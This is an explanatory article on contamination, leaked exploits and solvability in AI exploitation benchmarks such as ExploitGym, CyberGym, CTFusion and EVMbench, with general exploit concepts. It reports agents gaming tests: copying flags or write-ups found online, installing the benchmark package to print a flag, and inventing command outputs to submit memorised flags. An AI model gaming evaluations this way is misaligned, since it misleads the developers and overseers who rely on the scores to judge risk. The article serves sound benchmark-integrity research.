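# Data contamination and withheld reference exploits in AI security benchmarks

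## What an exploitation benchmark contains and what a working exploit shows

An AI security benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures what an AI agent can do with flaws in software. The agent is a language model connected to tools, usually a command line. It runs a command, reads the output and decides what to run next. In an exploitation benchmark, the agent starts from a known flaw and must turn it into a working attack. AI developers use the results to judge how much harm a model could do if misused. The results are reliable only if the agent did not already have the solution and each task can be solved.

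A vulnerability is a flaw in software that may let an outsider break its security. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2023-6702. The US government catalogues these in its National Vulnerability Database. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that each entry has a severity score from 0 to 10. A patch is the developers' fix for a vulnerability. An exploit is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to breach security, for example by running code that the attacker has no permission to run. A trigger input only sets off the flaw, often crashing the program, and gains the attacker nothing. Papers call it a proof of concept (PoC) or proof of vulnerability (PoV), which is confusing because "proof of concept" is also a common name for a full exploit.

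### From a crash to an exploit

Suppose a C program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name and copies in whatever the user types without checking the length. C doesn't stop the copy at the sixteenth byte, so a 200-letter name overwrites whatever lies next to that space in memory. That may include the return address, which is the location in the code where the processor continues when the current function ends. If so, the processor tries to continue at an address made of letters from the name. There is no code there, so the operating system kills the program.

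That long name is a trigger input. It proves that an outsider can reach the flaw and corrupt memory, but so far it only crashes the program. To build an exploit, the attacker has to work out which of the 200 letters landed on the return address, replace them with the address of some useful code, and keep the program running long enough to reach that code. Any of these steps may be impossible. If the program's copying routine can overrun by only one byte, and that byte falls in unused padding, the flaw is still real and the developers should still fix it, but there may be no input that gives an attacker control. The report of an illegal memory access will often look much the same whether or not the flaw can be exploited.

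Mitigations are defences that leave a vulnerability in place but make it harder to exploit. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves code and data to new places in memory on every run, so an address from one run is wrong in the next. A stack canary is a secret value next to the return address; the program checks it before returning and halts if it has changed. (Stack canaries are unrelated to the canary strings that benchmark makers put in their files.) Attackers do get past such defences, often by first making the program leak an address.

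Results from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, show how far a crash is from a working exploit. Its makers, Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, divided the path to a full exploit into 16 separately checked capabilities in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox (a walled-off region that holds a web page's objects), escaping that sandbox, and running code of the attacker's choice. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws. On the benchmark's standard set-up, only Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview reached the top tier, which it did on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. A test that stopped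 at the crash would have made these models look far more alike than they are.

### What the agent receives and what it must bring back

ExploitGym, which a group led from the University of California, Berkeley released in May 2026, has a wider range of targets and is the main example here. It grew out of an earlier benchmark, *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent in CyberGym mostly gets the code and a text description and must produce a trigger input. In ExploitGym, it starts with the trigger input and must turn it into a working exploit.

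By the account of Cheng and colleagues, the agent receives:

- the vulnerable source code and the scripts that build it
- a short description of the vulnerability, and the trigger input
- the compiled program and the script that launches it
- a connection to a second, remote copy of the program, which is the one it must attack

By default, the agent does not get the patch. The patch would save it a good deal of analysis by pointing to the exact lines that were wrong and showing what check they lacked. ExploitBench does the reverse, giving the agent the patch but no trigger input. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* calls the ExploitBench task the harder of the two because more defences stay on and the agent knows less about the flaw.

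To succeed, the agent has to run unauthorised code on the remote target and use it to retrieve a flag, a secret string that nobody can read without breaking the target's security. The idea comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams attack deliberately vulnerable programs and submit the flags as proof. Teams often publish write-ups afterwards explaining how they solved each challenge. ExploitGym generates new flags, so a model cannot score by remembering one, though it can still score by remembering a method.

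Reading the flag shows that an exploit works only if the agent has no easier way to read it, so ExploitGym blocks several easier ways. V8's stand-alone test program includes functions for running system commands and reading files, which would let an agent print the flag with one line of script. ExploitGym removes those functions. It also excludes certain script interpreters, because they are designed to run code and an agent could use them to do so without exploiting a memory error. For the Linux kernel, it stores the flag on a separate device that only a true administrator can open, so an agent that has become administrator only inside its own restricted part of the system can't read it. The agent must also have used the vulnerability named in the task, which a second AI model checks.

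An agent that captures the flag by the intended route shows that it can build an exploit and that one exists for this vulnerability under the test conditions. In the standard set-up, the mitigations are off and the agent has two hours. *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* (Huang, 2026) recounts one V8 task from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 began with a five-line input that tripped an internal check in V8's compiler, and 71 minutes later it had full code execution. The input caused that crash only in a debugging build of V8. In the normal build, which the agent had to attack, it produced a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 no longer succeeded when the mitigations were switched back on. It had exploited a real bug, but taking over somebody's browser would require more.

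A failure is much harder to interpret than a working exploit. The agent may have lacked the skill or time, it may have refused on safety grounds, or there may have been nothing to find.

### Where the 898 tasks come from

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 520 concern userspace programs (software that runs outside the operating system's core, such as the video library FFmpeg), 185 concern V8, and 193 concern the Linux kernel. The vulnerabilities come from public collections, which differ widely in what they publish alongside each flaw.

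| Target | Collection | Origin of the trigger input | Exploit and write-up in the collection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | OSS-Fuzz, by way of CyberGym | Google's fuzzer found it | No |
| Userspace programs | OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it and the makers inspected it | No |
| V8 | ClusterFuzz reports in Chromium's bug tracker | A test that V8's developers added with the patch | No |
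| V8 | Human reports in the same tracker | The reporter's attachment | Depends on the reporter |
| Linux kernel | kernelCTF | The makers cut it down from a full exploit | Yes, both |
| Linux kernel | syzbot | The fuzzer's small C program | No |

Three of these collections come from fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs and recording which ones break it. OSS-Fuzz does this continuously for open-source projects, and syzbot does it for the Linux kernel. Fuzzers find crashes but don't develop exploits from them, and in most cases people may never have tried to either.

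OSS-Fuzz also compiles its targets with sanitizers, extra checks that force a crash at the first illegal memory access. This helps find bugs but prevents exploitation, because the program stops before an attacker can build on the error. ExploitGym therefore rebuilt the programs without sanitizers. An error that a sanitizer reports may have no visible effect in the rebuilt version, which is one more reason a trigger input is weak evidence that a task can be solved.

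KernelCTF is a Google programme to which researchers submit working exploits against the Linux kernel. Each entry includes the exploit, a detailed description and a write-up. To turn these entries into tasks, the benchmark's makers used an AI agent to help reduce each exploit to a minimal trigger input, and they removed the details of the attack from the description. The agent being tested gets a folder that looks like the one for a syzbot bug, but the full solution is still on the public internet.

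A "No" entry means only that the collection itself contains no exploit. A researcher may still have published one on a blog.

Huang counts 898 tasks in the full ExploitGym corpus and 869 in the packaged release, version 1.0. The Chinese developer Z.ai also used 869 tasks for the results in its model card for *GLM-5.3*, so the smaller number is evidently the one in practical use. The difference has little effect on scores, since 100 solved tasks are 11.1% of 898 and 11.5% of 869. It would matter more if no model could solve the 29 missing tasks, because dropping them would raise every model's percentage without any change in the models. Reports of ExploitGym scores should therefore include the total number of tasks used.

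### Two errors in the score

Solutions can reach a model by two routes. One is training contamination, in which the model's training data included the task material or its solution. Every vulnerability in ExploitGym already had a public patch when it was added, so the model may well have read the patch that the agent does not receive. For the kernelCTF tasks, the exploit was also public, so the model may well have read that too. One precaution is to use vulnerabilities that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on blockchain programs, does this for part of its set because, as Yan notes, all 405 of its historical attacks were available online. The V8 bug that GPT-5.4 exploited also postdates that model's cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have simply recalled the exploit.

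Run-time leakage occurs when the agent finds the solution during the test, either by searching the internet or by reading files left in its environment. For example, a copy of a project's Git history, the record of changes to its code, may include the later commit that fixed the bug. When Z.ai ran *GLM-5.3* on CyberGym, it removed all Git information and allowed connections only to a few sites needed for installing tools, to stop the agent from cheating. ExploitGym also restricts network access to package installation and build tools. A cutoff date guards only against contamination, which a network filter does not prevent.

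Both routes raise a benchmark score, while unsolvable tasks lower it. Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks, of which *S* are solvable, and an agent solves *U* unaided and another *L* only because the solutions leaked. The published score is (*U* + *L*)/*N*, but readers want to know *U*/*S*, the share of solvable tasks that the agent solves unaided. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks are solvable and the agent solves 24 unaided and 6 through leaks, the published score is 30%, but its real success rate on solvable tasks is 40%. With 16 leaked solutions, the two errors would cancel and the published score would also be 40%.

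The errors do not generally cancel, because they distort different comparisons. Unsolvable tasks shrink every model's score by the same factor, *S*/*N*, which preserves the models' ranking but undermines absolute claims about their ability. A model that has solved nearly every solvable task will seem to have reached its own limit. Leaks vary between models, depending on the training data and the precautions in each test, so they can change the ranking.

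Developers take these scores seriously. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was a main reason for restricting its release. Anthropic also lists ExploitGym among the cyber evaluations in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A score that is too low could make a dangerous model look safe to release, which seems worse than an inflated score keeping a useful model from people who defend software.

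A reference exploit is a working exploit, held by a benchmark's makers, that proves a task can be solved. The next best evidence is that people have already solved the task, as a human team did for each of Cybench's 40 contest challenges during the original competition. However, contests also produce write-ups of the solutions. CVE-Bench, which covers 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, includes a reference exploit for its tasks. By Yan's account, reproducing and packaging each vulnerability took 5 to 24 hours of human work. ExploitGym has no complete set of reference exploits. Its kernelCTF tasks have been solved, but the solutions are public. Most of the vulnerabilities found by the fuzzer have no known solution that could leak, but there is also no proof that they can be exploited.

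## Tracing how published exploits reach a model

Details of most vulnerabilities become public gradually, across several documents. The first may reveal little more than that a bug exists, and the last may contain a complete exploit. What a model could have learned about a benchmark task depends on how much people published about that vulnerability and which of those texts were in the training data.

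### From private report to write-up

A researcher or an automated fuzzer usually first reports the flaw privately to the developers, often with an input that triggers it. A model cannot learn from this report while it is private, but many projects make their reports public once the fix has reached users.

The patch often becomes public before any announcement. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 CVEs whose records link to a patch on GitHub, which make up only about 7% of all CVE records. For 97.1% of them, the developers had committed the fix before the CVE came out. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147, so some gaps must have been far longer. A model can learn from the changed lines where the flaw is and usually what caused it. It may not learn that the change matters for security, because developers sometimes word such commits vaguely to avoid alerting attackers. Because of the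 gap, a fix can be in a model's training data even when the CVE is dated after the knowledge cutoff.

Developers often add a regression test in the same commit as a bug fix. The test is a small program that repeats the original failure, so that they will notice if the bug returns. It can also teach a model how to trigger the flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used these tests to recover trigger inputs for V8 bugs that Google's fuzzer had found, because the fuzzer's files were private. A model trained on V8's public code may therefore have seen the same input that ExploitGym gives the agent, next to the patch that it withholds.

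The advisory is a short public notice with the CVE number, the affected versions and the kind of flaw. It establishes that the bug exists and gives later documents a name for it, but building an exploit takes much more work. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 automated hacking systems, partly on a target with a known CVE. In about 57% of attempts at that kind of task, the system matched the target to the right CVE but could not build a working attack. Some systems could also consult a stored library of security knowledge, which helped reliably only when it held tested exploit scripts for the specific vulnerability.

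Exploit scripts can appear soon after a vulnerability is disclosed. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) looked at severe vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Where a public proof of concept existed, it appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. Flaws that attackers already use get unusual attention, so exploits for typical vulnerabilities probably take much longer to appear, if anyone writes them at all. Exploit code can give a model the whole attack, including details that apply to only one version of one program.

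In a write-up, the author also explains why each step works and sometimes describes what failed first, which makes it the best source for learning a technique. Write-ups of contest challenges often include the flag. If the contest used a fixed flag, a model that has memorised it can submit it without attacking anything. Peng and colleagues describe earlier tests in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up the computer's replies instead of running commands, and could produce a memorised flag that way.

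### Two kernel bugs compared

ExploitGym's two sources of Linux kernel tasks, Google's kernelCTF programme and the fuzzer syzbot, leave very different public records.

| What a model could learn | Bug from kernelCTF | Bug known only from syzbot |
|---|---|---|
| That the bug exists | Advisory and write-up | Crash report |
| Where it is | Patch and write-up | Patch |
| How to trigger it | Exploit code | The fuzzer's small C program |
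| Which technique works | Write-up | No source |
| The whole exploit | Exploit code | No source |
| The flag | No source: the benchmark generates a new one | No source: the benchmark generates a new one |

The kernelCTF material is easy to find. *Aftershock* (2026) cites the write-up for CVE-2023-4623, a file called "exploit.md" in Google's public security-research repository. The folder name contains the CVE number, so anyone who copies the repository for training collects the vulnerability's name and its solution together. With the syzbot bug, a model trained on the entire public record would still have to work out the exploit itself.

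An agent that remembered a kernelCTF exploit would probably still have to adapt it, because researchers write these exploits for particular builds of the kernel, and ExploitGym runs its kernels in its own virtual machines with its own defence settings. Of the 193 kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 22, Claude Mythos Preview solved 12, and none of the other five models solved more than one. Public exploits evidently did not make these tasks easy, although some of GPT-5.5's 22 solutions may have depended on them.

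Comparing success rates on the two collections doesn't reliably measure the leak, because every kernelCTF bug is known to be exploitable, while some of the syzbot bugs may not be. That difference alone could lead an agent to solve many more kernelCTF tasks than syzbot tasks, even if it had not memorized the published exploits.

The table's right-hand column can also change, because researchers publish exploits outside these collections. *Aftershock* cites one example, a four-part blog tutorial on exploiting CVE-2017-11176.

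### How many vulnerabilities get a public exploit

*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest count. It matches 470,921 proof-of-concept reports from 13 public platforms to the 234,982 CVEs on record in July 2024. Only 49,667 CVEs (21.1%) had at least one report.

This figure probably misses some public reports. Only 18.5% of the collected reports carried a CVE number, and the researchers could not match the rest. Some authors leave the number out by mistake, and others publish before one is assigned and never add it. Nine of the 21 databases the researchers considered were also unavailable because they had shut down or did not allow automated copying.

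The 21.1% figure probably overstates the number of exploits, though. A "proof of concept" here may only make a program crash, and more than half of the collected reports came from two ordinary bug trackers, those of Red Hat and the PHP language. Many reports were also incomplete. Eight participants tried to reproduce 150 vulnerabilities from the public reports and succeeded directly with only 42 (28%). Combining reports from different sources and asking a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors raised the success rate to 78.7%. A model that has read several incomplete accounts of the same bug might be able to combine them similarly.

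Narrower counts give much lower figures. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* matched proofs of concept from four sources to 7,031 CVEs, about 2% of the roughly 337,000 on record by March 2026, though it left out hardware, mobile devices and less common operating systems. A study that needed exploit code clean enough for training kept 4,503 CVEs, or 1.3%. None of these counts is limited to exploits that someone has run successfully. Together, they suggest that somewhere between a few per cent and a fifth of vulnerabilities ever get a public exploit.

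However, benchmark makers who want to be sure that a task is solvable tend to look for vulnerabilities that somebody has already exploited, which leads them to the minority with public solutions.

### Pre-training on web pages and code

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Blogs, bug trackers and public code repositories are natural sources for this collection, and Peng and colleagues point out that it may include anything publicly accessible on the internet. Outsiders can rarely check, because most developers of leading models do not publish a list of what they used.

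A model cannot necessarily reproduce a document from its training data. In general, models memorize repeated text much better than text that appears only once. A CVE's short description appears in many vulnerability databases, so a model is likely to retain it. A model is less likely to retain a long exploit from a single repository word for word, though it may still retain the general approach. Exploits for popular vulnerabilities have more copies. In the data Dang and colleagues collected, nearly half of the CVEs with any proof of concept had between two and five, and some of those were duplicates.

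### Training sets built from solutions

Developers also deliberately train models on exploits and write-ups, usually through fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on selected examples. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how hacking-contest platforms now serve both to test agents and to train them. One early system it lists, Cipher, was trained on 300 write-ups of exercises on the website Hack The Box.

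In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale. They wanted to train on full records of an agent's reasoning, its commands and the computer's replies. Contest organisers usually shut down the vulnerable servers afterwards, so agents can't practise on them. The researchers therefore had one language model play the contestant and another play the computer. They started from write-ups on the website CTFtime, discarded short ones and those without a verifiable flag, and left out every contest that appears in their three test benchmarks. This left 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 challenges from 543 contests.

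The model playing the contestant received only the challenge. The model playing the computer received the write-up and the flag, and used them to generate plausible replies. When the contestant got stuck, the computer model could include a short hint in its reply. The contestant had trouble finding flags without these hints, so the successful attempts contain some information from the write-ups, even though the contestant never received them. The researchers kept attempts that ended with the correct flag and fine-tuned several models on 9,464 of them. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, improved from 22.0% to 33.4% on the 323 usable test tasks, a gain of 37 tasks.

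Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, replaced the simulated computer with a real one. They rebuilt 658 old challenges as working software, after removing three that also appeared in the test benchmarks. They found write-ups for 150 of these challenges, deleted the flags and gave the agent one write-up as a hint. With the hints, six models solved an average of 217 challenges, up from 168. The other 508 challenges had no hints, so nearly all of the 49 extra solutions presumably came from the 150 that did. If so, a write-up without its flag raised the success rate on those challenges by about 33 percentage points.

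The researchers then deleted the hints from the recorded attempts, and two of them checked a fifth of the records for leftover or paraphrased hints. But if an agent tried the right approach because of a hint from the write-up, that approach is still in the record, and a model trained on the record can learn it. Fine-tuning on 486 attempts raised Qwen3-32B from 22.0% to 31.9% on the same test tasks, almost as much as Cyber-Zero's far larger set did.

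*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) reported a similar experiment with real vulnerabilities. The researchers took public exploit code for about 4,500 CVEs from the archive ExploitDB and had a stronger model rewrite it and add reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, to draft exploits from CVE descriptions and advisories. GPT-5.2 scored each draft out of 26 by comparing it with a public exploit. On 46 test vulnerabilities that let an attacker run code remotely, the average score rose from 6.58 to 9.38. On 22 path traversal flaws, which let an outsider reach files beyond the folder a program is supposed to serve, the average fell from 13.53 to 10.18.

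These scores are weak evidence of better exploitation because nobody ran the drafts and the scoring also rewards qualities such as clear documentation and avoiding side effects. Safer code accounted for 0.87 points of the 2.80-point gain, the largest share, while accuracy in targeting the flaw rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that path traversal depends more on memorised patterns and remote code execution more on extended reasoning, which their training examples emphasised.

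### Why excluding the test contests is not enough

Leaving the test contests out of a fine-tuning set prevents the model from learning those solutions during fine-tuning, but not during pre-training. Qwen3 may have been trained on write-ups of the test challenges before either team started, and so may the models that produced the training examples. The same problem applies to the 68 test vulnerabilities that Chen and colleagues used, which were absent from the fine-tuning set but whose exploits were on a public website.

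Even a perfect exclusion would leave the same techniques in the training data, because contest authors reuse ideas. Standard attacks on badly chosen encryption keys, for example, appear in many contests. Cryptography accounts for 228 of CTF-Dojo's 658 training challenges and 83 of the 323 test tasks. A model can therefore practise a technique on one contest and use it on another without having seen the second contest's solutions.

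Zhuo and colleagues argue that Cyber-Zero's models learned general patterns of reasoning rather than memorising particular solutions. Their results on training variety offer some support. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on a tenth of the challenges scored 58.2% on the easiest benchmark, slightly below its original 60.4%. Trained on all of them, it scored 73.6%. Learning widely applicable techniques could explain this improvement, but so could memorisation, since a larger collection is more likely to contain a close copy of a test challenge.

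Some of the gain may have little to do with security. Fine-tuning on records of an agent at work also teaches a model to issue one command at a time in the right format. In the Cyber-Zero study, SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model specialized for ordinary programming, initially solved nothing because it failed to follow the instructions. After fine-tuning, it solved 46.2% of the easiest benchmark. The general coding model it was built from had scored 34.1% without any security training, so much of the improvement was probably recovered ability to follow the format. That may also help explain why 486 examples worked nearly as well as 9,464.

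### Recalled solutions and learned techniques

Not every benefit from a write-up should count as contamination. Human security researchers learn by studying other people's exploits, and few people would consider their later work less skilled for it. For example, someone who reads that attackers often defeat randomised memory addresses by first making the program reveal one can try this on software the write-up doesn't cover. A model that does the same has acquired a real ability, and a benchmark should count it.

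Recalling one solution is different because it works on only one target. If a model remembers which sequence of operations exploits a particular kernel bug, its success is almost no evidence that it can exploit another. Recall also adds less to the risk of misuse, since an attacker could download the same exploit. An agent's success reflects skill if it would still have succeeded had nobody published a solution to that task, with the rest of its training data unchanged.

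Peng and colleagues count more as contamination. They object that hiding the software's names to prevent contamination does not remove a model's memory of exploitation patterns. That is true, but it is a problem only if the pattern belongs to a single target. If a pattern works across many programs, removing it would make the model look less capable than it is. ExploitGym's rules are closer to this view. The AI judge that checks each successful attempt is supposed to reject any that reproduces a known public exploit, but the rules do not ban known techniques.

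A model may also solve a task partly from memory. If a contest author reuses an old challenge with new names and numbers, a model that remembers the old solution only needs to change the details. Adapting a published kernel exploit to a different build can take much more work, and real attackers need that skill. But an agent that starts from a remembered exploit has skipped the hardest part of the task, finding a way to turn the crash into control of the machine.

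## Measuring how far contamination raises a score

The ideal experiment would train the same model twice, once with the published solutions and once without, and give both versions the same tasks. Nobody outside the developer can do this for a leading model, and even a developer would rarely pay for a second training run to check one benchmark. Researchers instead compare tasks the model may have seen with tasks it can't have seen, disguise familiar tasks, or read through individual attempts to find out where the answer came from. These methods usually change more than the model's exposure to the solutions, so researchers need to rule out other causes before attributing a gap in scores to contamination.

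### Old contest challenges and live ones

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live hacking contests in July and August 2025, before any write-ups existed. The same agents attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection from contests held between 2017 and 2023. The agents used three models and two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each combination had up to three attempts per challenge, with a limit of about $3 per attempt.

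| Model | Agent program | NYU CTF Bench | Live contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |

The average was 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% in the live contests. The live percentages are out of 176 challenges, so a score of 5.1% means nine solved. One lucky solve would noticeably change a single combination's score, but all six combinations did better on the old set, which chance is unlikely to explain. The old solutions could also have been in the models' training data, since the models' knowledge cutoffs run from April 2024 to early 2025.

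The live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked this with the weights that the website CTFtime gives to contests, which reflect who took part, how they placed and how the community voted. The old contests averaged 31.6 and the live ones 39.6, so by this measure the live contests were somewhat harder, which would widen the gap even without contamination. Each weight applies to a whole contest, however, so the researchers couldn't use it to match individual challenges by difficulty. They call their analysis suggestive and say that they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination.

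They also added an instruction to the D-CIPHER prompt telling the model to rely on its own reasoning and not use any pre-trained knowledge. Across GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 out of 360 to 35. They read this as a sign that much of the original success came from recalled solutions, but the evidence is weak. A model can't reliably ignore what it has learned, and the instruction may also discourage it from using ordinary security skills. The drop could also be due to chance. If each result counts as independent, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large when there is no real effect) is about 0.10.

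A third experiment examined run-time leakage by giving D-CIPHER a web search tool. Its success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, which is an increase from 68 to 130 solved across three models and 180 challenges. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and followed a write-up in the other 8. If most of these attempts succeeded, they would account for the whole gain. In one case the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and printed the one it needed.

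The prompt encouraged this behavior by requiring every plan to begin with a web search and giving an example plan that suggested researching "techniques and solutions". An agent that could search but didn't have to might cheat less. Some searches were legitimate. On one challenge, the agent read general tutorials on attacking compiled programs and then worked out the attack from the target, much as a human contestant would.

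### How harder tasks can look like contamination

Suppose a model has never seen a solution to any task in an old set or a new one. It solves 24% of easy tasks and 4% of hard ones, regardless of the tasks' age. Half the tasks in the old set are easy, compared with a tenth in the new set.

| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 120 of 500 | 24 of 100 |
| Hard tasks solved | 20 of 500 | 36 of 900 |
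| All tasks solved | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

The totals nearly reproduce the gap in *CTFusion* without any contamination. The shift from half to a tenth is large, but benchmarks do show differences in success rate as wide as the one assumed here. On NYU CTF Bench, the six combinations solved an average of 26.7% of the miscellaneous challenges and 4.8% of the forensics ones. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues found that agents did best when the known trigger input was under 10 bytes long, and succeeded only about 10% of the time when it was over 100 bytes. A newer set with more forensics challenges or longer trigger inputs would produce lower scores even if the model had memorized nothing.

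The gap between the totals disappears when the rows are compared, because the model solves 24% of easy tasks and 4% of hard ones in both sets. If it had memorised old solutions, it would have a higher success rate on the old tasks within a row. This comparison only works if the difficulty labels are independent of the model's own results. The labels could be based on the number of human teams that solved each challenge or, more roughly, on the length of the trigger input.

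A second check is to run an older model whose training data ended before either set appeared. It cannot have seen any of the solutions, so a gap between its scores on the two sets suggests that one is harder. Contamination is a good explanation only if the newer model's gap is clearly larger. However, an old model may solve so few tasks that its gap is mostly noise.

### EVMbench, where the gap ran both ways

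A difference in difficulty can also hide contamination. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026. It covers 120 vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The vulnerabilities come from 40 code repositories from public audit contests, and about 36 of those repositories predate August 2025. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, added 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested.

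The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, detected 47.5% of the vulnerabilities in the old set. On the new attacks, it detected 13 of the 20 that the researchers could grade, or 65%. Of the eight set-ups tested on the new attacks, seven scored higher on them than on the old set. Contamination should have made the old scores higher instead. The most likely reason is that the new flaws were easier to detect. Each new task contained exactly one flaw, which somebody had already found and used, while many of the old repositories contained several, some of them subtle. The old scores may still include some memorised answers.

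Exploitation scores, by contrast, fell. The best agent earned 61.1% of the available points on EVMbench's tasks, but none of the five agents tested on the 22 new cases carried out a profitable attack (0 successes out of 110). The conditions for the new cases were also much stricter. The agents worked on a copy of the real blockchain without hints, and an attack counted only if it ended with a net profit. The researchers accept that part of the drop reflects this stricter setting, and say that they have no direct evidence of memorisation.

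OpenZeppelin (2026), which audits smart contracts, criticised EVMbench on March 2, two weeks after its release. It noted that the best-performing models had training cutoffs between May and August 2025, after many of the contest reports had come out. EVMbench blocks web access to prevent run-time leakage and includes a canary string so that developers can filter its files out of future training data, but neither precaution addresses reports that a model has already seen in training. It is reasonable to infer from the dates that the models had seen such reports, but OpenZeppelin did not measure any effect on scores.

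OpenZeppelin's second criticism is better supported. To limit the risk of memorised answers, it concentrated on audits dated after August 2025, and found at least four "high severity" vulnerabilities that it says nobody can exploit. In two of them, the arithmetic checks built into the contract's programming language cancel the transaction before the attacker gains anything. In the third, the attacker is supposed to reuse a signature on a second network, but the signature is valid only on the first. In the fourth, the attacker is supposed to collect a refund twice by cancelling an order twice, but the contract erases the order's owner at the first cancellation and refuses the second. OpenZeppelin reviewed only part of the benchmark, and it had a commercial interest in the subject because it was preparing its own AI security products. OpenAI and Paradigm do not appear to have replied publicly.

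The disputed vulnerabilities can make a score look inflated by contamination. Only about four of the 40 repositories date from August 2025 or later, and all four disputed vulnerabilities are in this group. An agent that correctly finds nothing wrong with the code loses a point for each one, which lowers its score on the newest tasks, just as contamination of the older tasks would make the newer scores look low by comparison. A benchmark maker therefore has to check that the newest tasks are valid before using them as the clean half of a comparison.

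### Before and after the knowledge cutoff

Splitting one benchmark by date avoids some of these problems, because the makers chose all the tasks in a similar way and score them under the same rules. Wang and colleagues did this with CyberGym, in which the agent gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. They divided the vulnerabilities by whether disclosure came before or after each model's cutoff, and kept the four models that had more than 50 tasks from after their cutoff.

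| Model | Solved before cutoff | Solved after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the later tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 also tried the tasks without any description of the flaw, and solved 3.5% of them overall and 3.5% of the later ones (5 of 142). These results are the best evidence that contamination can have little effect on a security benchmark.

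This evidence is weaker than it looks because the later groups are small. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the advantage on older tasks runs from minus 8 to plus 6 percentage points. An advantage of 6 points would be more than half of the model's score, and this test would have missed it. For GPT-4.1, the interval runs from about zero to 8 points. The results rule out a very large effect, but a smaller one that matters is still possible.

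CyberGym also has less to leak than some other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues argue that the reasoning needed to build a trigger input is not public, so a model can't retrieve it. The collection holds no exploits or write-ups either, so we can infer little from a null result here about ExploitGym's kernelCTF tasks, whose full solutions are public.

Researchers also can't repeat the test on current models with the same data. A date split needs a steady supply of new tasks, and CyberGym's newest vulnerability dates from April 2025. According to the cutoffs that OpenZeppelin lists, the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 runs to May 2025 and that of GPT-5.2 to August 2025, so CyberGym has no vulnerabilities from after either model's cutoff.

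In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues had five models look for vulnerabilities in open-source Java programs, 81 of which had a CVE from before 2023 and 19 a CVE from 2023 or later. o3-mini showed the clearest drop, with an overall score of 0.70 on the older CVEs and 0.44 on the newer ones (p = 0.03). GPT-4o found 80% of the older vulnerabilities and 58% of the newer ones. The other three models showed no significant change.

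The researchers call this split inconclusive, and the choice of dividing date may explain why. The split was made at January 2023, but the models' training cutoffs fall between October 2023 and October 2024, and only one vulnerability had a CVE from 2024. Most of the "new" group may therefore also have been in the training data, especially for the two Claude models, for which the split could hardly have shown an effect. The vulnerable code is also often years older than its CVE, so the training data may include much of a program's code but no description of the flaw.

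### Open-source and private code

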